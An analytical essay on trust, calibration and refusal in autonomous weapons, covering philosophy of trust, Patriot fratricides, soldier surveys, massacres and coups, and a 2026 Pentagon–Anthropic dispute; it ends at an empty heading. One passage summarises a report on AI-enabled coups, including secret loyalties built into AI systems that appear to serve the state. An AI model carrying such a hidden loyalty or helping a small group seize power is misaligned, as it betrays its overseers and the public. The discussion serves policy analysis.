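Some philosophers think it is a category mistake to call a machine trustworthy. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tests whether AI can meet five conditions of trust. The person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it is competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it fails. She may also feel betrayed if it fails, and she expects it to act out of goodwill or because it ought to. Ryan finds that AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. The risk-assessment view requires only the first three, and Ryan considers it an account of reliance rather than trust.

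Ryan was responding to an expert group set up by the European Commission, which had called for "trustworthy AI" in 2019. *Keep Trusting*, which defends the phrase, reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, objected to it in similar terms. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* contains a milder version of Ryan's view, in which talk of trusting an AI tool is a metaphor for trusting the people who design and use it. On that version, a soldier who says he trusts the sentry gun means that he trusts the engineers and his commander, even if he doesn't realise it.

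Ryan's argument covers only AI built for particular tasks, because in 2020 he considered general AI speculative. Systems have since become much more general. This makes them more competent, but Ryan already accepted that machines could be competent. Generality does not by itself give them goodwill or make them answerable for a shooting.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, and that things with functions have obligations of a kind. A heart ought to pump blood. Nobody blames a heart that doesn't, but it has still failed by the standard its function sets. An AI system also has a function, which comes from its designers or from what it has been successful at, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it tends to fulfil that function in the way it should under normal conditions. They add that people constantly speak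 of trusting their cars. Anyone who thinks trust requires the possibility of betrayal has to say that these people are mistaken.

Ordinary speech is weak support, since people also say that a car refuses to start. Two of Kelp and Simion's critics, J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup, raise a more serious problem, using the example of YouTube's recommendation system. Its function is to keep people watching, and it might do that perfectly by feeding them conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that the system would then be entirely trustworthy at keeping people watching, but deny that it would be trustworthy at doing the right thing. Likewise, a gun whose function is to stop vehicles could be trustworthy at that while killing every driver. A designer could avoid this by making sparing civilians part of the gun's function. But the villagers would still depend on what the designer chose, whereas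 a guard can notice that following his orders would kill an innocent woman, even if whoever wrote them did not.

Kelp and Simion also discuss the philosopher Fei Song's view that people can trust a whole network of people and machines if its human members have goodwill and its machines are reliable. This view fits an army well, since a gun never operates without engineers, technicians and officers. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some group unjustly even if every person in it means well and every machine works. At the village, for example, well-meaning engineers might have tested the gun mainly on vehicles from their own country, and a well-meaning officer might have placed it on the only road to the maternity clinic.

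Other philosophers have looked for an attitude between full trust and bare reliance. Donati argues that dealing with autonomous systems is more morally complex than relying on an object but falls short of genuine trust. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, thinks one kind of trust consists in no longer questioning whether something will do its job, as a climber might with a rope. This describes the soldiers asleep behind the gun, who may need such trust to sleep. It is the wrong attitude for the gun's handler, whose job is to keep questioning whether the gun will work.

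Armed forces can define "trust" as they please, and some avoid the problem by doing so. RUSI, a British defence think tank, uses "trust in AI" to mean expectations about how a system will behave, without supposing that it has intentions or morals. This is what others call reliance, and calling it trust is harmless if everyone remembers the definition. Ryan worries that they won't, and that talk of trusting machines will draw attention away from the people responsible for them. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) examines British, American and Australian defence documents and finds that they focus so much on making military AI trustworthy that they pass over whom the armed forces will use it against, and why. A villager might care more about that than about the definition of trust, since she could accept that the sentry gun was extremely reliable and still object to the army that had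 put it there.

### Using a weapon without trusting it

An army can be justified in using a weapon without trusting it, just as it can with a rifle. Baker accepts that trust and reliability raise significant problems, but he denies that they justify a ban on autonomous weapons, even when added to the problems of control, accountability, motive and dignity. His earlier comparison of these weapons with mercenaries and dogs led him to judge some of the most common objections overstated, misguided or dependent on outside circumstances.

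The comparison is persuasive against the view that an army may use only trustworthy weapons. It is less persuasive as a case against every ban, because a ban can rest on how governments are likely to use a weapon. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines forbids its members to lay them even where only soldiers would step on them, because farmers and children had stepped on too many. Someone could agree with Baker that a well-placed sentry gun is no worse than a dog and still favor a ban because they expect governments to place many of these guns badly.

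Simpson defended the use of some autonomous weapons four years after arguing that villagers could not trust them. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) disputes an argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom a court should try. The designers built it to act in ways they could not foresee, the commander did not order the attack, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow argues that someone must be answerable for killing in war, so armies must not use such weapons.

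Simpson and Müller reply that people who hand a dangerous task to an agent not competent to do it are responsible for what follows. A warlord who arms children is responsible for the people they kill, however independently the children act. For less autonomous machines, they borrow the engineering idea of a tolerance level, which for a bridge specifies the loads and weather it must withstand. If the bridge collapses under a lorry heavier than the posted limit, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if a once-in-300-years flood carries it away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

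Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can have a tolerance level too, and that it need not be zero. They judge a weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly, not only by the total number of deaths. At the village, a gun that endangered fewer villagers than a human guard would, and also kept the guard safe, would be easy to defend on these grounds. A gun that saved the guard by doubling the danger to people on the road would not be, even if it reduced total deaths.

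The comparison with a bridge works less well when something goes wrong. Investigators can usually tell from the wreckage whether a bridge met its standard. A gun is more like another of Simpson and Müller's examples, the malaria drug mefloquine, which makes a small proportion of patients hallucinate. One wrongful shooting would not show whether the gun was within its limit, just as one patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug is. Investigators would need the records of every gun of that model on every road where it had stood, and the army that owned the guns might well have classified those records.

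## Do soldiers' attitudes to autonomous weapons match the weapons' reliability?

Soldiers who work beside a sentry gun may never see its failure records, but they still have to decide how much to depend on it. Their dependence is calibrated when it matches the gun's reliability, and they can err by depending on it too much or too little.

| | The gun is reliable | The gun is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
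| The handler depends on it heavily | The gun does its work and the guards can stay out of danger | The gun shoots the wrong people or lets a bomb through, and nobody steps in |
| The handler hardly depends on it | She overrules good decisions, or keeps guards on the road whom the gun could have replaced | Her own judgement protects the village, though the army has wasted its money |

A handler is well calibrated if she depends heavily on a reliable weapon or hardly at all on an unreliable one. Depending too little can be as deadly as the more familiar error of depending too much. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of too little dependence, because the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected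 its output. The Navy's investigation gave a slightly different account, in which the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members under great stress reported that it was descending toward them. On either account, the crew would have done better to rely on the system.

A soldier whose trust in a machine is well calibrated may follow it more often than it is right. Suppose the gun recommends firing or holding fire, its recommendation is right 90 percent of the time, and the handler knows nothing else about the vehicle. She is right 90 percent of the time if she always follows the gun, but only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time if she overrules it at random in one case out of ten. Overruling it helps only if she can pick out the cases it gets wrong, and it is more likely to be wrong about unlit vehicles.

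### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first week of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Scharre explains that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery was in a mode that required a person to approve each shot, and its crew approved this one.

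The crew could not see the aircraft, and according to the British inquiry, their screen showed a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the jet's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide and no direct link to their battalion headquarters. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet because its flight path was changing. It also found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the crew's training had not covered false alarms well.

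American investigators were harsher about the crews. Scharre reports that an internal Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic identification equipment had also performed badly in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired on and destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft. Nobody was killed.

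The Army then kept its Patriot launchers on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, one battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. A real missile would have left the crew very little time, so the operator brought the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so this amounted to an order to fire, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten. A Patriot missile launched and hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Investigators never established why it hit his jet, though it may have locked on simply because he was nearby.

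The Tornado is the clearer case of too much dependence. The operator who readied the launchers on 2 April believed a false track, but his worse mistake was thinking that the Patriot would not fire until he ordered it to. Trusting its classifications more or less would not have corrected that mistake, because he misunderstood what the switch did.

It is also hard to say how much soldiers should have relied on the Patriot. It fired at targets in 11 engagements during the invasion, and two of them, or 18 percent, killed friendly airmen. Army investigators called this rate unacceptable. But 60 batteries were operating while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board pointed out that this gave them millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Measured against those chances, the failure rate was tiny. Both figures are accurate, but a crew looking at an alarm needs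 to know what share of alarms are false. As with the classifier in the village, that share can be large when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

Scharre concludes that such accidents are "normal" in complex systems that leave people little time to react, by which he means they are rare but eventually inevitable. He also thinks the crews kept the system from shooting down more friendly aircraft by halting it after each mistake.

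### Do soldiers follow machines too readily?

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on a machine uncritically and "algorithm aversion" for rejecting a machine's good advice. Until recently, hardly anyone had tested soldiers for either.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave an aircraft-recognition test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the results with those of 702 young civilians with some university education who had taken the same test in nine countries in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then got a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 8.3 percent of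 cases and civilians did so in 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but skill might also explain it. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of how well someone understood the task.

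The cadets also changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6 percent). The civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response as good calibration, and it was sensible given the description. But the experimenters had decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. A manufacturer's assurances about a sentry gun could mislead the same cadets.

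The experiment's figures for algorithm aversion are too high, because many of the people counted as "rejecting" correct AI advice must already have had the right answer and had nothing to change. Both groups were recorded as rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of the easier trials, but the advice was correct in only about half of those trials, so people would have had to reject it nine times out of ten. The same way of counting makes the figures for automation bias too low, because a person who was already wrong could not switch to the wrong answer.

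Israeli researchers used a more realistic set-up in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of an AI system that helps officers choose targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no sign of automation bias, though he warns against relying heavily on a single study.

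These participants were too cautious only if the AI was at least as accurate as the officers. More detail removed their hesitation, but that isn't clearly an improvement, since an AI can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. The participants may also have known about the controversy over Lavender and Gospel, the AI systems Israel used to find targets in Gaza, which could have made them more careful in an experiment than they would be on duty.

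Other research suggests that experts may resist bad advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts worked in their own field, the bias was much weaker or absent. The Australian Army Research Centre found that participants in realistic simulations that recorded behaviour may not consider an AI system's information at all.

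The Patriot crews were also experts doing their own work, with lives at stake, but unlike the participants in these experiments, they had almost nothing to check the machine against. A cadet could look at the wing again, while the crew had only a symbol the software had produced and an unanswered electronic query. People in that position will depend on the machine however sceptical they are, unless they are willing to do nothing while a missile flies toward them. At the village, a second camera that the handler controls might therefore do more than a lecture on automation bias to help her match her trust to the machine's reliability.

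More accurate machines may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A handler who has watched the gun make 5,000 correct decisions has little reason to examine the next one closely, and her inattention will usually do no harm.

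Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, want designers to slow operators down, for instance with "reflection machines" that prompt them to reconsider their reasons. This could work well for a planned air strike, when an officer has an hour to decide, but a Patriot crew with a minute to decide could not answer many questions. Jovchevski and colleagues also think that uncritical deference is wrong in itself, because operators have a duty to exercise their own judgement when the stakes are high. If they are right, calibration is not enough, because a crew that blindly obeyed a perfect machine would be perfectly calibrated and still be neglecting its duty.

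### What soldiers will accept

Most research on soldiers' attitudes measures what they say they would prefer or tolerate. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) describes a 2014 and early 2015 survey of about 450 American ground controllers and observers, who direct air strikes from the battlefield. Respondents chose between crewed aircraft and drones in various scenarios. The controllers preferred crewed aircraft when troops were under fire, according to a summary published by the Modern War Institute at West Point.

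Macdonald and Schneider expected experience to make controllers more favourable to drones, but found no statistically significant effect. Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat had about the same preferences as those who hadn't. Those who had spoken to drone pilots more than usual were about twice as likely to prefer drones, but this difference could have been due to chance. Human pilots flew all of these drones remotely, so the controllers' reluctance can't have been about handing decisions to software. It may have had more to do with wanting a pilot who shared some of their danger, which would support Simpson's view that people doubt the commitment of a force that risks nothing.

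In 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24, about going into combat alongside robots with different degrees of autonomy (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2020). Only 3.3 percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling if a human operator controlled every function, and 6 percent if the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. When the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in a defined area, the share who were at least somewhat willing fell to 51.7 percent. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would refuse if the robot could decide on force independently, but their figures for the three services (41.9 percent of navy trainees, 48.2 percent of army and 50 percent of air force) average a little under half, and many of the rest were unsure.

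The trainees were responding to descriptions of autonomy and did not know how well any of the robots worked. Galliott and Wyatt suspect the wording affected the answers a good deal, because a few trainees rejected even a robot under full human control. That description would include the remotely operated gun turrets Australian forces already use.

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports an October 2023 survey of people much closer to the decisions. Paul Lushenko, an American officer who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, questioned officers there and at the Naval War College. The United States will draw its generals and admirals from among such officers. He divided them into five groups. Four groups read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and the fifth read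 a description without these details. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five. Trust was lowest for strategic decisions under machine oversight, 18.8 percent below the fifth group's. For battlefield AI under machine oversight, the category closest to the sentry gun, officers supported the technology significantly more than they trusted it.

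Lushenko considers this gap between support and trust a serious problem and thinks officers may feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare they don't believe in. That may be true of some of them, but it can also be reasonable to support a weapon one doesn't trust. An officer who expects an enemy to field fast autonomous weapons might sensibly want his own side to have them and also want to watch them very closely. The gap becomes dangerous if an army buys the weapons because its officers support them and then drops the supervision that the officers' distrust warranted.

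In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), nearly 100 officers at the same colleges each rated their trust in nine imaginary AI systems that differed in nine features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for the least precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise, as good calibration requires, though one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Average trust was 0.68 when people and software shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 when the system put the most civilians at risk.

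Younger people may be less demanding. Lushenko reports for the Modern War Institute that when he repeated the survey with nearly 500 American officer cadets at civilian universities, they trusted the systems more than their future commanders did. They were also more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission. This seems to conflict with the good performance of the West Point cadets, but Lushenko's cadets were rating descriptions and had no wrong advice to reject.

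### Reliance, trust or approval?

These researchers define "trust" differently. Macdonald and Schneider define it as willingness to use an aircraft, as opposed to confidence that the aircraft can do the job. Lushenko's later article defines it as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. Both definitions describe reliance and don't require goodwill or a commitment from the weapon, so an officer could give the gun the highest score and still agree with Baier and Hawley that it is not the kind of thing one can trust.

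The answers also don't quite fit the definitions, because some of them express approval, a judgment that the army ought to use the system. In Lushenko's experiment, putting an AI system under international regulation raised trust by about 0.09, almost as much as raising its precision from the lowest level to the highest. Regulation might lead to better testing, but one officer said he wanted it so that the system's use would comply with international law, which is a reason for approval. The Australian trainees may also have been judging whether robots ought to be used, since a person can refuse to deploy beside a robot because it might shoot him or because he thinks it is wrong for a machine to kill.

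The U.S. Army has tried to develop a better way to measure soldiers' trust. In 2023, the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, and *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng et al., 2025) describes its work with 114 soldiers at six events. Some soldiers planned imaginary battles on a table, and others used armed drones and four-legged robots in a simulator, in mock combat or with live ammunition. Researchers filmed units and gave soldiers questionnaires, often both before and after they used the machines. The questions compared the AI with a "battle buddy" in tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding shooting one's own side.

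Watching soldiers use real weapons is a much better way to study calibration than asking them about imaginary ones, partly because real weapons break. In one live-fire event, all three drones broke and the exercise had to stop. The legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers finished a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues report their methods but not how the soldiers' trust changed. They also concluded that their questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust. The answers fell into four groups, which covered how well the machine functioned, how dangerous it was and how it compared with a soldier, plus a fourth that made little sense.

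None of the attitude surveys can show whether soldiers trust autonomous weapons too much or too little, because none compares the answers with a real weapon's performance. If half of a class of trainees refuse to serve beside a robot, they may be prejudiced against a reliable machine or sensibly wary of an unreliable one. To find out, an army would have to record how often the weapon was right and how often its handler overruled it, separately for lit and unlit vehicles, which it could do on a training range without ammunition. The West Point experiment came closest by checking whether people followed wrong advice, but the advice was random answers labelled as coming from an AI.

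### Is "trusted" a description or a sales pitch?

Armed forces already call many of their planned systems "trusted", and *Trusting technology to wage war* objects that they often take that trust for granted. The Australian navy has announced that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", and a chart in the Australian army's strategy ends with "Trusted Autonomy" replacing existing vehicles. In its strategy for responsible AI, the Pentagon values trust because it "enables rapid adoption" of new technology. Such language shifts attention from how an army will use its weapons to how it can get soldiers and the public to accept them. By defining future weapons as trusted, it also makes anyone who distrusts them look like an obstacle.

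The engineers reply that soldiers will have to work with these machines and can die from depending on them too much or too little. The deaths of Main, Williams and White show that more than vocabulary is at stake. In *Trust in AI*, which builds on work by the defence company QinetiQ, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue for an "appropriate" level of trust and want commanders who know enough about AI to challenge it. They add that better technology isn't enough for this, and that armies also need to change their training and how they organise their headquarters. American defence documents also often call for trust in proportion to what a system can do, as *Trusting technology to wage war* acknowledges.

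Soldiers' trust in a weapon needs to be calibrated to its reliability. A good way to tell calibration from salesmanship is to ask whether a programme could succeed by making soldiers trust the weapon less. If the sentry gun fails with one unlit vehicle in twenty, a calibration programme should teach its handler to doubt it after dark, even if she then asks the army to replace it. Trainers whose programme is judged by how many units adopt the gun have no reason to teach her that.

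But even when soldiers' trust matches a system's reliability, that does not answer the critics' question about how the system is used. Shereshevsky, writing about work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or attack every target. In his illustration, human analysts identify a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces fifty a day. An officer could check all fifty and reject every mistake, so that his trust matched the system's reliability, and his army could still destroy far more of a city than it could have before.

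## Should a delegated force be able to refuse orders?

Suppose the commander declares a curfew and orders the guard to shoot anyone who uses the village road after dark. That evening a lorry brings home farm workers who have not heard about the curfew, and the guard lets them through. The commander will now wonder whether the guard will obey the next order, but the villagers have more reason to trust the guard.

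Both are judging him sensibly. He is less reliable than he seemed if his task is to do whatever the commander orders, but if it is to guard the road within the law, he has just done it well. Jones's account of trustworthiness allows for this kind of conflict.

On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police were ordered to shoot anyone who was outside during a curfew. At Kafr Qasim, an Arab village, they shot dead nearly fifty people who were coming home from work and did not know about the curfew, which the army had announced that afternoon. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same order, but most did not carry it out. Judge Benjamin Halevy convicted several of the men in 1958 and wrote that the illegality of such an order flies above it like a black flag.

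### When must a soldier refuse?

Under American military law, soldiers must presume that an order is lawful, and they disobey at their own risk. The presumption does not cover an order that plainly directs a crime. A soldier who obeys such an order cannot use it as a defence if he knew it was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has a similar rule for war crimes. An order excuses a soldier only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The Red Cross goes further in its study of customary law, concluding that every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

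The word "manifestly" keeps this duty narrow. A gunner told to shell a house may have no way to know how many civilians are inside, so the law leaves that judgement mostly to the officer who gave the order. A soldier must refuse only when anyone could see that the act was criminal, as with the farm workers on the lorry. Many people expect more of a soldier's conscience, but soldiers have often found even this duty too hard to carry out.

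### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, an American infantry company entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting to fight. The soldiers met no resistance and killed 347 unarmed people by the Army's later count, or 504 according to a memorial at the site. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a scout helicopter with two crewmen, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn. He marked wounded villagers with smoke so that soldiers would help them, and then saw soldiers shoot them.

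Thompson landed and argued with Lieutenant William Calley, who outranked him and told him to mind his own business. Thompson later saw soldiers advancing on a bunker where villagers were hiding, and he landed between them. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers, coaxed about ten people out, and persuaded other pilots to fly them to safety. His crew also pulled a living child out of a ditch full of bodies. His angry reports helped bring about an order to stop the killing.

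Nobody had ordered Thompson to shoot anyone, so his intervention went beyond refusing an order. Some of the men on the ground did refuse. Robert Maples, a machine-gunner, testified that Calley told him to fire on people in the ditch and he would not, but others did the shooting. One soldier's refusal prevents a massacre only if the commander needs that soldier, or if the soldier is also willing to intervene.

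Congressman Mendel Rivers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, reportedly thought Thompson was the one who should be punished, because he had turned guns on his own side. In 1998 the Army gave Thompson a medal for the rescue. Calley argued that he was following orders, but a military jury convicted him of murder in 1971. The judge had instructed the jury that a soldier's obedience is "not the obedience of an automaton", but an autonomous weapon does obey that way unless someone builds it to refuse some orders.

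### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, held out in the Russian parliament building while tens of thousands of supporters gathered outside. The plotters planned for the KGB's special forces, Alpha and Vympel, to storm the building before dawn on 21 August with help from army and interior ministry troops.

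Alpha's officers thought they could take the building, but only by killing a great many people on the way in. They told their commanders they would not do it. Army generals who were supposed to support the attack also held back. The assault never took place, and the coup collapsed that day.

The people who tell this story had reason to embellish it, because by the end of the week having refused looked much better than having hesitated. Accounts also conflict about whether anyone gave a final order to attack. Conscience was probably not the only motive. In January, Alpha had stormed the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, in an operation in which fourteen civilians died, and Gorbachev then denied having ordered it. Officers who expected their principal to disown them again had a selfish reason to stay out.

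Two years later, Yeltsin unlawfully dissolved the parliament, and when its supporters took up arms he ordered the same units to storm the same building. They balked again. They went in only after tanks had shelled it, and they talked the defenders into surrendering. The units had spared Yeltsin by refusing to attack for the plotters, but they were almost as reluctant to attack for him. He had reason to be furious, but their reluctance probably saved the lives of many people inside the building.

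### A force that never refuses

Rulers who worry about refusal have often looked for forces with fewer ties to the people they may be ordered to shoot. Bahrain recruited former soldiers in Pakistan for its security forces during the protests of 2011. Italian rulers hired foreign mercenaries for a similar reason, according to Leeson and Piano. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that autonomous weapons would be the extreme case, because a dictator could turn them on his own people without fearing that they would change sides.

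People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the government running. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI systems can do this work, a small group may no longer need anyone's consent. The report describes three dangers. Leaders could openly build systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

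Suppose a coup needs ten units, and each unit's commander independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Replacing the units with machines that obey anyone who has the right codes would remove the risk of refusal for plotters who get the codes.

Real commanders do not decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, so one public refusal can lead to many more, and a convincing radio broadcast can prevent them all. Commanders' ability to refuse is therefore a more erratic check than the calculation implies. But plotters can't be sure in advance whether commanders will obey, and that uncertainty probably deters some coups.

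A ruler with today's weapons would still need people. A sentry gun has a handler and technicians, and someone has to bring it ammunition. Any of them could refuse, or quietly remove a fuse. The number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs is therefore important. It falls gradually as machines take over more of the work, so no single purchase of guns marks the point at which it becomes too small.

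### Soldiers obey, and machines can have limits

The ability to refuse orders may offer little protection, because soldiers usually obey. Most of the company at My Lai did, and evidence from Iraq suggests that many soldiers would not even report a comrade who killed an innocent person. Refusal may also achieve nothing. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army into Beijing against protesters. A court martial sent him to prison, and his troops went in under other officers and killed many people.

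This shows that the check is weak, but a weak check can still be worth keeping, particularly against orders that need thousands of people to carry them out. The reply would be stronger if machines could provide a better check, and in one respect they might. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that designers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build systems that won't help anyone seize power illegally, and to have outsiders check them for secret loyalties. Fear of a court martial would not deter such a system from refusing an order, and it would not wait to see who was winning before it decided.

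However, an autonomous weapon would be easier to corrupt than a soldier. Whoever controls the updates to ten thousand guns could remove a legal limit from all of them at once, while no officer can change the consciences of ten thousand soldiers overnight. A limit can restrain the person at the top only if that person cannot switch it off alone. A government could require several officials in separate institutions to approve any change, much as some nuclear forces require two people to launch a missile. This would also slow down urgent repairs, and generals would object with some justification.

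A machine can also refuse wrongly. Suppose commanders give a weapon 100,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful, and its software blocks 95 percent of the unlawful orders and 1 percent of the lawful ones. It then blocks 95 unlawful orders and 999 lawful ones, so about nine in ten refusals are errors. Some of those errors would leave soldiers undefended under fire. An enemy who learned what makes the weapon hold fire could also exploit that, for instance by putting a child in every truck.

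Designers can reduce the harm by having the software send a doubtful order to a second officer instead of blocking it. This works much better for an order to clear a village, which can wait ten minutes, than for an order to shoot down a missile. It also suits the law, since most manifestly unlawful orders can wait. Massacres and coups take hours, and somebody usually has to repeat the order many times.

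### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the U.S. government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, went to court over who may set such limits. Anthropic makes Claude, a general-purpose language model that American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to enforce them.

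At first nobody seemed to object to the restrictions. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop those two.

Anthropic had different reasons for objecting to fully autonomous weapons and to mass surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that the best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might be critical for national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more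 reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He did object to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up.

Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers, and he offered to help it switch. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the law already limits what the military may do and that no company should add limits of its own. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused,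 he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

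Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum justifying this. He argued that the company's terms constrained the military beyond what the law required, that it had sought a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a restriction. He also cited an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did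 not object to that use.

Michael feared that Claude might stop working during an operation. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) put the case more carefully in the only outside brief that supported the government in the appeals court. It argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public.

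### Two courts, two answers

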